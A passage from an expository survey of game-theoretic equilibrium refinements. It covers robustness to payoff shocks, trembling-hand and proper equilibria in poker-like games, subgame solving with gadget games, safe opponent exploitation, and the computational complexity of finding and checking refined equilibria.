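Taking the outside option is subgame perfect if the players expect (D, R) after entry, and it even results from a proper equilibrium, but it is not robust to a small chance that player 1 has payoffs that always favour entering and choosing U. If an ordinary player 1 took the outside option, player 2 would respond to entry with L, and the ordinary player 1 would then enter to get 3. An ordinary player 1 cannot mix between the outside option and entering either. D gives at most 1, so an ordinary player 1 who enters must plan U. Player 2 then chooses L, which makes entering strictly better than the outside option.

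Forward induction leads to the same conclusion without any unusual payoffs. A player who gives up a certain 2 must be hoping for 3, so player 2 should expect U. Govindan and Wilson (2009) formalise this reasoning in *On Forward Induction* using weakly sequential equilibrium. After an unexpected move, players must assign positive probability only to strategies that could have led there and would be optimal in some weakly sequential equilibrium with the same outcome, if any such strategies exist. "Enter, then D" yields at most 1, so it never qualifies. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe find that symmetric purification cannot justify forward-induction arguments.

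The difference between robust behaviour and robust outcomes matters when someone designs the rules of a game. In an example by Oliver Hart and John Moore, a buyer values a good at either 14 or 10. The buyer announces the value and pays that price, but the seller can challenge an announcement of 10. A challenge triggers fines and a further offer designed to expose a lie. If both know the value for certain, the buyer tells the truth in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the seller receives the full value.

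Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in 2012 that small doubts about the value can leave no equilibrium in which both parties report truthfully with probability close to 1. Takahashi and Tercieux proved that there is still an equilibrium in which the seller almost always receives the full value. But the same doubts may also create equilibria in which the seller does much worse, and their theorem gives no reason to expect the parties to coordinate on the better one.

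### When shocks destroy communication

Harsanyi's shocks can remove informative equilibria in cheap talk, where an informed sender sends a message with no direct effect on payoffs to a receiver, who then acts. Suppose a shop assistant knows which of two products suits a customer and earns the same commission on both. In one equilibrium, the assistant recommends the suitable product and the customer buys it. Now suppose the assistant also has a slight private preference for selling one of the products, unrelated to which one suits the customer. Almost every assistant then strictly prefers to sell the product they like and would recommend it to every customer who followed their advice. Their recommendations contain no information about suitability, so customers ignore them.

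Diehl and Kuzmics (2014), in *The (non-)robustness of influential cheap talk equilibria*, prove that in a class of models where the sender's preferences do not depend on the facts, only the equilibrium in which messages convey nothing survives any small uncertainty about those preferences. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* explains that this is because such a sender cares only about how often the receiver takes each action. The sender can achieve the same frequencies while ignoring the facts, so an informative strategy is never the only best response.

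The result depends on shocks that are unrelated to the facts. Dilmé's shocks can differ at every end point, so they may give the assistant a small preference for selling whichever product suits the customer, which would preserve honest advice. Diehl and Kuzmics similarly find that some informative equilibria are robust when lying slightly lowers the sender's payoff. For games with two possible facts, Kuzmics (2025) finds that not all equilibria survive when the sender's preferences depend slightly on the facts, but at least one robust equilibrium gives the sender the highest payoff available in any equilibrium.

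With more possible facts, whether an equilibrium survives depends on which messages the sender uses under each fact. If the sender mixes the same two messages under two different facts, the sender must be exactly indifferent between them under both. The shocks under the two facts will generally differ, and the receiver cannot offset both with one adjustment in behaviour. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* draws a graph linking each fact to the messages sent under it, and shows that an equilibrium with a closed loop in this graph cannot survive a whole range of shocks. In some cases no informative equilibrium survives even if the sender cares slightly about the receiver. For example, a salesperson who cares slightly about customers may be unwilling to persuade them to risk a costly mistake.

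Shocks can also stop players from responding to past events that no longer affect anyone's payoffs. *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Infinite Horizon Perfect Information Games* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2012) studies games without a fixed end in which players remember only a limited number of past moves. The last player who remembers such an event faces the same future whether or not it happened. With a private payoff shock, this player almost always has a single best action, which is the same in both cases. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier player, back to the event itself. The only purifiable equilibria with limited memory are therefore Markov equilibria, in which behaviour depends only on the parts of the past that still affect payoffs. This rules out punishing an opponent for an old offence that no longer affects payoffs.

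## Do trembling-hand strategies do better against opponents who make mistakes?

In a two-player zero-sum game such as heads-up poker, a minimax strategy guarantees the value of the game against any opponent, but it may not take full advantage of the opponent's mistakes. Suppose player 2 can end the game with 0 for both players, or continue and let player 1 choose between winning 5 and winning 1. Player 2 should end the game, so its value is 0. Planning to take 5 and planning to take 1 are both minimax strategies, because each guarantees player 1 at least 0. But if player 2 continues by mistake in one game out of a hundred, the first plan wins 0.05 per game on average and the second only 0.01. Taking 5 remains better however rare the mistake is, so only that plan belongs to a perfect equilibrium.

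Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017) point out in *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* that a Nash strategy only has to maintain the value of the game, so after a big mistake it might give back everything the opponent has just lost. If player 1 had a third option that paid 0, planning to use it would also be minimax.

Choosing a perfect equilibrium avoids this at no cost in guaranteed value, since all Nash strategies in a zero-sum game are minimax.

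For the same reason, refinement can only choose among minimax strategies. Matching pennies has just one equilibrium strategy, so refinement changes nothing, and that strategy earns 0 even against an opponent who shows heads 60% of the time. A refined strategy also will not take a small risk to profit from a frequent mistake. Suppose player 1 can accept 0 or set a trap that wins 5 if player 2 errs and loses 0.01 otherwise. Every minimax strategy accepts the 0, although the trap would earn 0.49 on average against someone who errs one time in ten.

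### Past and future mistakes

*Practical Performance of Refinements of Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Lisý, 2014) distinguishes mistakes an opponent has already made from those still to come. A player who takes a payoff of 5 instead of 1 after the opponent errs exploits a past mistake. To exploit a future mistake, a player must give the opponent a chance to make one. For example, player 1 may be able to take 0 at once or move to a position where player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 but would lose 1 by making a mistake. Sequential equilibrium allows either choice, because player 1 expects no mistake. Taking 0 at once is weakly dominated, however, so normal-form perfect and quasi-perfect equilibrium both require player 1 to give player 2 the chance to err.

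Even a quasi-perfect equilibrium strategy can fail to fully exploit an opponent's mistake. In a game that Čermák and colleagues take from Peter Bro Miltersen and Troels Bjerre Sørensen, player 2 hides a penny and player 1 wins 1 by guessing which side is up. Before the guess, player 2 may also give player 1 a gift worth 1, which a rational player 2 never does. If player 2 gives the gift by mistake, quasi-perfect equilibrium allows player 1 to guess in any way, because the mistake may be equally likely whichever side is up.

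Suppose player 1 plans to guess heads after a gift. A player 2 who has hidden tails then loses only 1 by giving the gift, while one who has hidden heads loses 2. Under Myerson's proper equilibrium, applied to complete plans, the smaller mistake is much more likely, so player 1 should expect tails and guess tails instead. Player 1 can avoid this contradiction only by guessing each side half the time, which earns an average of 1.5 after any gift.

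### Letting only the opponent tremble

Selten's trembles affect both players, but a computer program may not need to guard against its own mistakes. *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines* (Farina and Sandholm, 2021) therefore introduced one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium for games between a "machine" player and an imperfect one. Only the imperfect player trembles. Apart from the trembles, that player's strategy must be a best response at every decision point, while the machine's must be an ordinary best response to the trembling strategy. A one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium is a limit of such strategy pairs as the trembles vanish. Every two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall has one, and it is always a Nash equilibrium. Dropping the machine's trembles also makes the equilibrium easier to compute.

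Farina and Sandholm require the imperfect player to make any sequence of k moves with probability at least εᵏ, so two mistakes in a row can be much rarer than one. They use an example to show why a single minimum for all sequences would not work. The imperfect player should stop and win 2. If they continue by mistake, the machine can either end the game at 0 or let them move again, in which case one action wins them 1 and the other loses them 2. The machine should end the game, since the imperfect player would presumably choose to win 1.

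If the sequences "continue, then win 1" and "continue, then lose 2" each have a minimum probability of 0.01, an imperfect player who continues as rarely as possible does so with probability 0.02 and then has to choose the losing action half the time. Letting this player move again gives the machine an expected gain of 0.5, so it wrongly does so. Lowering both minimums equally doesn't correct this. With minimums of 0.01 for continuing and 0.0001 for each longer sequence, a player who continues by mistake then chooses the losing action only 1% of the time. Letting the player move would now give the machine an expected loss of 0.97, so it ends the game.

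Farina and Sandholm warn that one-sided trembles are unsuitable outside zero-sum games because they can leave empty threats in place. In the entry game, for example, if the machine is the entrant and the imperfect player is the established firm, the entrant never enters by mistake. The established firm therefore loses nothing by planning to fight as long as the entrant plans to stay out, and the entrant may stay out to avoid a fight.

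### Tests against imperfect opponents

To measure how much the choice of equilibrium matters, Čermák and colleagues calculated the best and worst results that any Nash strategy could achieve against each of various imperfect opponents. They then checked where the results of refined strategies fell between these limits. The games were Leduc hold'em (a poker game with six cards), a version of the bidding game Goofspiel with four cards per player, and randomly generated game trees.

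The trembling-hand strategies faced three kinds of opponent. Some played unfinished strategies from counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), an algorithm that approaches equilibrium by repeatedly playing against itself and adjusting its choices. Others used Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of moves by simulating many continuations. The third kind played a logit QRE to model human error.

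All the refined strategies did much better than the worst Nash strategy and usually came close to the best. The undominated, quasi-perfect and proper strategies differed very little from one another. In Leduc hold'em, where each player first puts 1 into the pot, their average winnings differed by at most 0.00006 against the CFR opponents, 0.008 against tree search and 0.03 against QRE. The undominated strategy did best against very noisy QRE opponents, which is unsurprising because Čermák and colleagues had computed it as the Nash strategy that earns the most against an opponent who moves completely at random.

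The main exception was against tree-search opponents in Goofspiel, where the refinements fell further short of the best Nash strategy. These opponents chose among the right plans but in the wrong proportions, and refinements are not designed to exploit that kind of error.

In two-player games, undominated equilibria are the same as normal-form perfect equilibria, so applying Selten's basic idea to complete plans achieved nearly everything that a choice among minimax strategies could. The comparison does not cover strategies that give up the minimax guarantee, which might have won much more.

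Farina and Sandholm compared one-sided quasi-perfect strategies with ordinary Nash strategies from two commercial optimisation programs. They tested both on larger games, including the end of a real hand played by Libratus, the first AI system to beat top specialists at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The opponents were strategies that CFR had produced over 10,000 rounds of training.

The refined strategies usually won more. The improvement was on the order of 1% of the game's value in Goofspiel and much larger in the poker games and Liar's dice. However, measuring gains as a percentage of the game's value exaggerates them when that value is close to zero. An unrefined strategy sometimes did better by chance, for instance against the less exploitable opponents in Liar's dice. Farina and Sandholm call the experiment a "smoke test" and caution that it doesn't show a significant advantage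 against humans, whom they did not test.

### Counting only the mistakes one can see

Even one-sided trembles assume that the opponent may make every possible mistake. In *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2022) argues that it is more natural to assume that the opponent is as rational as possible apart from the mistakes the player has observed. A player who sees an irrational bet knows that the opponent makes this bet with positive probability, but has no evidence of other mistakes.

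Observable perfect equilibrium expresses this as a single constraint. After an unexpected action, the opponent's probabilities of taking it with each hand they might hold must add up to at least ε. The equilibrium is a limit of Nash equilibria of these constrained games as ε goes to zero. It depends on what the player has seen, so the player calculates a new one after each further observation.

Ganzfried's example is a simple poker game in which each player puts 0.5 into the pot. Player 1 then receives a winning or a losing hand with equal probability and bets 0, 1 or 2. Player 2, who cannot see the hand, calls or folds. In equilibrium, player 1 bets 2 always with a winning hand and two-thirds of the time with a losing one. Player 2 calls that bet one-third of the time. Player 1 never bets 1, and player 2 may plan to call a bet of 1 with any probability from 1/2 to 2/3.

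Extensive-form perfect, quasi-perfect and one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium all keep this whole range. A theorist can choose trembles that make a mistaken bet of 1 twice as likely with a winning hand as with a losing one. Calling then loses 0.5 on average, the same as folding, so any probability of calling is a best response.

Observable perfect equilibrium selects 5/9. The table shows how much player 1 loses by betting 1 instead of playing optimally with the same hand.

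| Probability that player 2 calls a bet of 1 | Loss with a winning hand | Loss with a losing hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 5/9 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0.333 |

If player 2 calls less than 5/9 of the time, betting 1 costs player 1 less with a losing hand than with a winning one. A player 1 who has to bet 1 occasionally would therefore do it only as a bluff, and player 2 should then always call. If player 2 calls more than 5/9 of the time, player 1 would bet 1 only with a winning hand, and player 2 should then always fold. By calling exactly 5/9 of the time, player 2 gains 1/9 from the mistaken bet whichever hand player 1 holds, which is more than any other equilibrium strategy guarantees.

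Proper equilibrium also leads to 5/9 when applied to complete plans, by the same reasoning as in the Christmas game. Ganzfried shows that it keeps the whole range when applied separately at each decision point, because it then does not compare mistakes made with different hands.

The right response still depends on why the opponent erred. Someone who bets 1 may wrongly believe that 1 is the best size. Ganzfried suggests that calling half the time would then make sense, as in the equilibrium of a game without bets of 2. Ganzfried recommends using any such information about how an opponent thinks, and offers the refinement for cases without it. Ganzfried argues for the refinement from this analysis and did not test it in matches.

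### Gadget games

Trembles can also improve play against an opponent who makes no mistakes. Large poker programs first compute a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and then refine it during play for the part of the game they have reached. Refining it is difficult when the opponent has hidden cards, because the probability of each hand depends on how the opponent played earlier. A method called unsafe solving assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint. If they haven't, the new strategy may be easier to exploit than the blueprint.

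A gadget game avoids this danger by giving the opponent a choice before the part of the game to be solved. In the *resolving* version, for each possible hand, the opponent either enters that part or takes what a best response to the blueprint would have earned there. Any equilibrium strategy for the program then does at least as well as the blueprint against every hand. In the *max-margin* version, the opponent chooses which hand to hold, and the program maximises its smallest improvement on the blueprint across all hands.

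Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) show in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* that these guarantees leave a lot undecided. In their modified matching pennies, player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails, and player 1 then chooses heads, tails or forfeit. Player 1 gets 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −1 for forfeiting. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads and tails with probability 0.5 each, so the game is worth 0.5 to player 1.

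Suppose player 1's blueprint is to forfeit half the time and otherwise choose heads. It earns 0 on average if player 2 has chosen heads and −0.5 if player 2 has chosen tails. In the resolving gadget game, player 2 can accept these results or let player 1 choose again. Player 2 accepts them if player 1's new strategy would do at least as well in both cases. Player 1's choice then doesn't affect the result of the gadget game, so even the blueprint is an equilibrium strategy there. In the full game, however, player 1 has to choose.

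The table compares four strategies for player 1 that are all equilibrium strategies in the resolving gadget game. A strategy's exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent gains against it beyond the value of the game.

| Player 1's strategy | Guaranteed average payoff | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint: forfeit or heads, half the time each | −0.5 | 1 |
| Always heads | 0 | 0.5 |
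| Heads 3/4, tails 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Heads 1/2, tails 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The third strategy is the only equilibrium strategy in the max-margin gadget game. It improves on the blueprint by 0.75 in both cases, but it isn't optimal in the full game.

Kubíček and colleagues propose *gadget game sequential equilibrium*, which requires the opponent to take each added action with a small probability that shrinks to zero. The rest of the game needs no trembles. In the example, player 2 then sometimes lets player 1 choose again, so player 1 never forfeits. This rules out the blueprint but may still allow many mixtures of heads and tails.

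The relative sizes of the trembles therefore matter. Kubíček and colleagues call these relative sizes the prior, and recommend making each tremble proportional to how often the opponent's part of the blueprint would reach the corresponding situation. Like unsafe solving, this uses the blueprint as evidence about the opponent's hand, but it still guarantees that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the old one.

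In the gadget game, a rational opponent may never enter with certain hands, even though a rational opponent may often hold them in the full game. These trembles ensure that the program plays sensibly against those hands too; they do not represent the opponent's mistakes.

Kubíček and colleagues tested the idea in Goofspiel, Leduc hold'em and Liar's dice. For each game they took 25 blueprints from different stages of CFR training and generated 20 more at random. Adding the trembles did not make the resulting strategies more exploitable and often made them less so, in some cases reducing exploitability by more than 50% compared with unrefined solutions. The resolving gadget game benefited most. With trembles based on the blueprint, it did better in Leduc hold'em than the max-margin version, which researchers had long considered superior. It also performed about as well as unsafe solving.

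The methods then played each other in larger versions of Goofspiel and Liar's dice. Unsafe solving did well in Goofspiel and poorly in Liar's dice, while the max-margin solutions did the opposite. The resolving version with blueprint-based trembles did consistently well in both.

Refinement cannot help if the gadget game has no good equilibrium to select. Suppose the blueprint for rock-paper-scissors is always to play rock. Only that strategy beats scissors every time, so requiring the program to do at least as well as the blueprint in every case forces it to keep playing rock. An opponent who plays paper always wins.

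With more than two players, even this guarantee fails, because one opponent's gain may be another opponent's loss. In *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, Li and Huang (2026) measured the most that any one player could gain by deviating. Unchecked updates to the blueprint raised this amount beyond a small tolerance in 12% of cases in three-player Leduc poker and 80% in the simpler Kuhn poker. They propose calculating an upper limit on the increase after each update and keeping the blueprint if the limit is too high. This check rejected every harmful update in their tests.

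### Modelling the opponent's errors

To exploit a habitual error, a player has to estimate what the opponent does and deviate from equilibrium. Safe exploitation limits the loss if the estimate is wrong or the opponent adapts. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, require that the player still expect at least the value of the game. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines a looser standard, under which a strategy is ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε.

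In matching pennies, exploiting an opponent who shows heads 60% of the time means risking five times the expected gain. A player who wins when the coins match earns an average of 0.02 per round by showing heads 55% of the time, but risks losing 0.1 per round if the opponent adapts. Always showing heads earns an average of 0.2 and risks 1.

In poker, the trade-off between exploiting an opponent and becoming exploitable can be better. One way to manage it is the restricted Nash response, which Michael Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007. The player solves a modified game in which the opponent follows an estimated strategy with probability p and otherwise plays freely. At p = 0 the solution is an equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the estimate. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, applied a version of this method to Leduc hold'em.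 Against one opponent who called too often, and whose strategy they knew exactly, p = 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability.

In practice, the player has to learn the opponent's strategy from play. Li and Huang's program treats a habit as exploitable only once the data clearly distinguish it from equilibrium play. It then computes a restricted response, calculates the most that this exact strategy could lose on average, and rejects the strategy if that loss exceeds a fixed limit. A wrong estimate of the opponent's strategy can therefore reduce the program's winnings but cannot push its expected loss over the limit.

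The program played 24 scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em, with 800 hands per match and an exploitability budget of 0.15 chips per hand. By the end of the matches, it had gained an average of 0.209 chips per hand over equilibrium play. A best response with perfect knowledge of each opponent would have gained 1.169. Playing a full best response to the estimated strategy half the time gained 0.227, slightly more than the program, but its exploitability reached 2.04, nearly 14 times the budget.

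The budget also protected the program against opponents who adapted. One opponent played a best response to the program's current strategy in every hand. A version without a budget lost 1.79 chips per hand to this opponent, while the program's expected loss was at most about 0.063 chips in any hand. Another opponent pretended to have a weakness and then punished attempts to exploit it. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand to this opponent, while the version without a budget lost 1.25.

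Learning is slow when the errors are small and spread over many decisions. Li and Huang estimate that it takes about 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, but 800 hands provide only tens of observations of each kind of situation. Of 12 opponents with such errors, the program began to exploit one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000.

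Hidden cards make it even harder to model an opponent, because a player often doesn't learn which hand the opponent held when betting. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) finds that, even in small two-player games, existing methods fail to model opponents who never change their strategy. A player using a refined equilibrium strategy doesn't need such a model, so they can take advantage of a mistake the first time it occurs.

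## Can these equilibria be computed?

For two-player zero-sum games, computer scientists can now find an example of most of these refinements in polynomial time, which grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the game tree. For other games, nobody knows a polynomial-time method even for Nash equilibrium, and with three players it is hard just to check whether a given equilibrium is perfect.

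### Weights on sequences

A player who faces 30 separate yes-or-no decisions has over a billion complete plans. The sequence form, which Bernhard von Stengel developed in 1996, avoids listing them. A sequence is the list of a player's own actions leading to some point in the game tree, so a player never has more sequences than the tree has points. The player with 30 separate decisions has only 61 sequences, including the empty one.

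*A Characterization of Quasi-Perfect Equilibria* (Gatti, Gilli and Marchesi, 2020) represents a strategy by giving each sequence of a player's actions a weight, which is the product of the player's probabilities for those actions. The empty sequence has weight 1. Wherever the player moves, the weight of the sequence leading there equals the sum of the weights of the sequences that extend it by one action at that point. Dividing an extended sequence's weight by the weight of the sequence it extends gives the probability of the added action.

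Take the earlier one-player game in which the player can accept 1 immediately (Out) or move on (In) to a choice between a good option worth 1 and a bad one worth 0. The weights satisfy

r(Out) + r(In) = 1 and r(In, good) + r(In, bad) = r(In),

and the expected payoff is 1 − r(In, bad).

These expressions are all linear. In a two-player zero-sum game, the expected payoff is also linear in each player's weights, so a linear program, which maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, can find a minimax strategy. Standard software solves linear programs quickly.

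### Trembles as lower bounds

The program represents trembles as lower bounds on the weights. For extensive-form perfection, every action needs a probability of at least ε at its own decision point, so r(In, bad) must be at least ε·r(In). For quasi-perfect equilibrium, Miltersen and Sørensen showed in 2010 that it is enough to give every sequence of d actions a weight of at least εᵈ, so r(In, bad) must be at least ε² regardless of how often the player chooses In.

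Suppose ε is 0.01. Under the first rule, a player who chooses In 99% of the time ends up with the bad option at least 0.99% of the time and expects a payoff of at most 0.9901. Choosing In only 1% of the time raises this maximum to 0.9999, so the player prefers Out. Under the second rule, the player can expect 0.9999 either way. Players therefore allow for their own future mistakes under proportional bounds but ignore them under fixed bounds.

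Miltersen and Sørensen's bounds lead to some quasi-perfect equilibria but not all. Gatti and colleagues obtain all of them with bounds that shrink faster for longer sequences. With two players, the bounds can be polynomials in ε, but with three or more they sometimes have to be ratios of polynomials.

### Why one tiny tremble is not enough

A refined equilibrium is a limit as ε goes to zero, and the solution for one small ε may differ from it. Suppose action A earns 1 more than action B if the opponent makes two particular mistakes, which happens with probability ε². A earns 0.001 less than B if the opponent instead makes a third mistake, which happens with probability ε. A's expected advantage is ε² − 0.001ε. This is positive at ε = 0.01, so a solver would choose A. But B is better for every ε below 0.001, so B is the correct choice in the limit.

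The weights also lose information as they shrink. In the example with Out and In, r(In) is ε and r(In, good) is ε − ε². Both go to zero, and the ratio of their limits, 0/0, doesn't determine what the player should do after In. Before the limit, r(In, good)/r(In) is 1 − ε, which goes to 1, so the player should choose the good option.

Miltersen and Sørensen found a formula for an ε small enough to lead to the correct limit for quasi-perfect equilibrium, and Gabriele Farina and Nicola Gatti found one for extensive-form perfection. But the formulas give values far smaller than necessary. In *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games*, Farina, Gatti and Sandholm (2018) report a value of about 10⁻⁵⁸⁸³ for quasi-perfect equilibrium in Leduc hold'em with five ranks of card. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds such a number to zero. Exact fractions avoid the rounding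 but make the solver very slow.

### A basis that stays optimal

Farina and colleagues found a way to use much larger values of ε. If a linear program of this kind has a solution, it has one at a corner of the set of permitted weights. A basis is a choice of which variables may be nonzero at that corner, and the constraints then determine their values. Each value is a ratio of two polynomials in ε, so one basis describes a solution for a range of trembles. The basis is stable if it remains optimal for every sufficiently small positive ε.

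The algorithm solves the program at a moderate ε, such as 1/10, and tests whether the resulting basis is stable. If it isn't, the algorithm halves ε and tries again. The test writes each optimality condition as a series in powers of ε, whose sign for small enough ε is the sign of its first nonzero term. The series for A's advantage over B, for instance, starts with −0.001ε, so the test rejects A even if the solver chose it at ε = 0.01. When a basis passes, the algorithm takes the limit of its solution as ε goes to 0.

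In five-rank Leduc hold'em, this procedure stopped at ε = 1/2560 and found a quasi-perfect equilibrium in about 7 seconds, while the method based on the formula took 28 minutes. With nine ranks, the tree has about 55,000 points, and the older methods failed to finish within six hours. This procedure found a quasi-perfect equilibrium in under a minute and an extensive-form perfect one in 23 minutes. Both took longer than an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which took 5 seconds.

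### Two-player zero-sum game trees

The table covers zero-sum trees with perfect recall. It follows a survey in Ganzfried's *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, which added the last row in November 2026. "Ranked" trembles follow Myerson's rule that worse mistakes are much rarer. Kristoffer Arnsfelt Hansen and Troels Bjerre Lund found an algorithm for quasi-proper equilibrium, which combines this rule with van Damme's assumption that players ignore their own future mistakes. The second algorithm for normal-form proper equilibrium comes from *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026).

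| Equilibrium | Mistakes that players consider | Polynomial-time algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Trembles that only shape beliefs | Miltersen and Sørensen, 2006 |
| Normal-form perfect | Trembles over complete plans | Miltersen and Sørensen, 2006 |
| Normal-form proper | Ranked trembles over complete plans | Miltersen and Sørensen, 2008; Zhang and colleagues, 2026 |
| Quasi-perfect | Others' trembles, not one's own future ones | Miltersen and Sørensen, 2010 |
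| Extensive-form perfect | Separate trembles at each decision point | Farina and Gatti, 2017 |
| One-sided quasi-perfect | Trembles by the imperfect player only | Farina and Sandholm, 2021 |
| Quasi-proper | Others' ranked trembles, not one's own future ones | Hansen and Lund, 2021 |
| Observable perfect | Mistakes already seen | Ganzfried, 2023 |
| Extensive-form proper | Ranked trembles at each decision point | Ganzfried, 2026 |

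### Ranking three actions

Ranked trembles are harder to put into a linear program than ordinary ones because their minimum probabilities depend on which actions are worse, and that depends on the strategies the program is meant to find.

Ganzfried avoids this circularity with a fixed set of permitted probabilities. Suppose a player has three actions at a decision point. The player may choose them with probabilities in the proportions 1 : e : e², where e is the small parameter. At e = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.901, 0.090 and 0.009. The player may also assign these proportions to the actions in any of the other five orders, or use any mixture of the six resulting strategies.

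If the actions pay 3, 2 and 0, the player does best by giving the largest probability to the first and the smallest to the last, for an expected payoff of 2.88. Swapping the first two probabilities lowers it to 2.07. Maximising the payoff therefore ranks the mistakes correctly even if the order isn't known in advance, and each worse action is exactly e times as likely as the next better one. If the two best actions tie, the player may give either of them any probability from 0.090 to 0.901, while the third still gets 0.009.

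Ten actions can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Instead of listing these orders, Ganzfried describes the same set with a table of 100 extra variables, in which every row and column adds up to the weight of the sequence leading to the decision point, so the resulting program has polynomial size. Ganzfried then finds a basis that remains valid for all sufficiently small e and takes the limits of the ratios between weights, as in the example with Out and In.

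In that example, extensive-form properness requires Out, because playing In creates a risk of slipping. Normal-form proper and quasi-proper equilibrium both allow In, so algorithms for those concepts do not solve this problem. Ganzfried credits ChatGPT with a substantial role in developing the theorem and its proof. The result guarantees polynomial running time but not practical speed, and no efficient implementation exists yet.

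### General-sum games and games with more players

Finding an equilibrium outside two-player zero-sum games takes more than a linear program. It amounts to finding a fixed point, a point that a function maps to itself. PPAD is the class of problems no harder than finding a fixed point of a function made of linear pieces. FIXPₐ is the corresponding class for approximating a fixed point when the function may also multiply variables together. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for a complete problem of either class.

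Refinements that always exist are at least as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium, because every refined equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium (*On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria*, 2026). The table shows that they are also no harder to find in normal-form games. With three or more players, "finding" an equilibrium means coming within a chosen distance of an exact one. An exact answer may be impossible to write as fractions, since in some games every profile that meets Myerson's condition for approximate perfection at a given ε contains irrational probabilities (*PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions*, 2023).

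| Task in a normal-form game | Two players | Three or more players |
|---|---|---|
| Find a Nash equilibrium | PPAD-complete | FIXPₐ-complete |
| Find a perfect equilibrium | PPAD-complete | FIXPₐ-complete |
| Find a proper equilibrium | PPAD-complete | FIXPₐ-complete |
| Check a Nash equilibrium | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Check a perfect equilibrium | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Check a proper equilibrium | NP-complete | NP-hard |

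*Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard* (2008) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given Nash equilibrium of a three-player game is trembling hand perfect, even if the equilibrium is in pure strategies and the payoffs are integers. This means no polynomial-time algorithm can decide it unless P = NP. The note calls the result arguably "a deficiency of the trembling hand solution concept". A two-player equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither strategy is weakly dominated, but that test is not sufficient with three players, so one has to find suitable trembles or show that none exist.

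Proper equilibrium is hard to check even with two players, and *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) contrasts this with perfect equilibrium. Checking a proper equilibrium could be harder than finding one because an algorithm that finds one can also report the trembles that support it, as formulas in ε, while someone given only the strategies has to look for the trembles.

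Gatti and colleagues report that checking quasi-perfection in game trees takes polynomial time with two players and is hard with three or more. All these results assume perfect recall. Without it, finding a Nash equilibrium is NP-hard even in a one-player game, according to *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014).

Path-following methods work with any number of players but are not guaranteed to run in polynomial time. They start from an altered game that is easy to solve and follow its equilibrium as the alteration is gradually removed. Hou, Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Computation of Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, alter the payoffs with logarithmic terms, much as Harsanyi did in 1973, and prove that their path leads to a normal-form perfect equilibrium. Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization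 of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium*, use an entropy term at each decision point to reach a sequential equilibrium.

### Proper equilibrium in trees and polytopes

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues settled the complexity of finding a normal-form proper equilibrium in a game tree, a question Miltersen and Sørensen had raised in 2008. The problem is PPAD-complete with two players and FIXPₐ-complete with three or more, the same complexity as finding a Nash equilibrium.

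The obvious method is to sort all complete plans by payoff and give each a much smaller probability than the one before, but a tree can have exponentially many plans. Zhang and colleagues prove that computing the probabilities this way is at least as hard as counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit, a problem with no known efficient method.

Zhang and colleagues rank sequences instead of complete plans. A sequence's value is the highest payoff available to a player who follows it, and a sequence with a lower value must have at most ε times the weight of one with a higher value. Many mixtures of plans produce the same sequence weights. The researchers use this freedom to show that, for small enough ε, at least one of these mixtures also ranks the complete plans correctly. In the limit, the two methods lead to the same equilibria.

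The shortcut fails in polytope games, a broader class in which linear constraints define each player's strategies and the corners of the resulting shape are the pure plans. Finding a proper equilibrium in these games is NP-hard, even with two players who have identical payoffs. The proof starts from the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Zhang and colleagues build a game in which any equal split would be one of the first player's plans, ranking just above a special plan. Properness makes the special plan much rarer than any equal split. The second player's best action depends on which of these is more common, so we can tell from that action whether an equal split exists.

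According to Zhang and colleagues, this is the first natural class of games in which finding a refined equilibrium is harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, unless the standard complexity classes collapse.

### Learning with trembles

Kroer and colleagues put the limit for finding a Nash equilibrium by linear programming at roughly 100 million points in the game tree. For larger games, researchers use learning methods such as CFR. It records each action's regret, which is how much more that action would have earned than the strategy in use, and chooses actions with positive regret more often.

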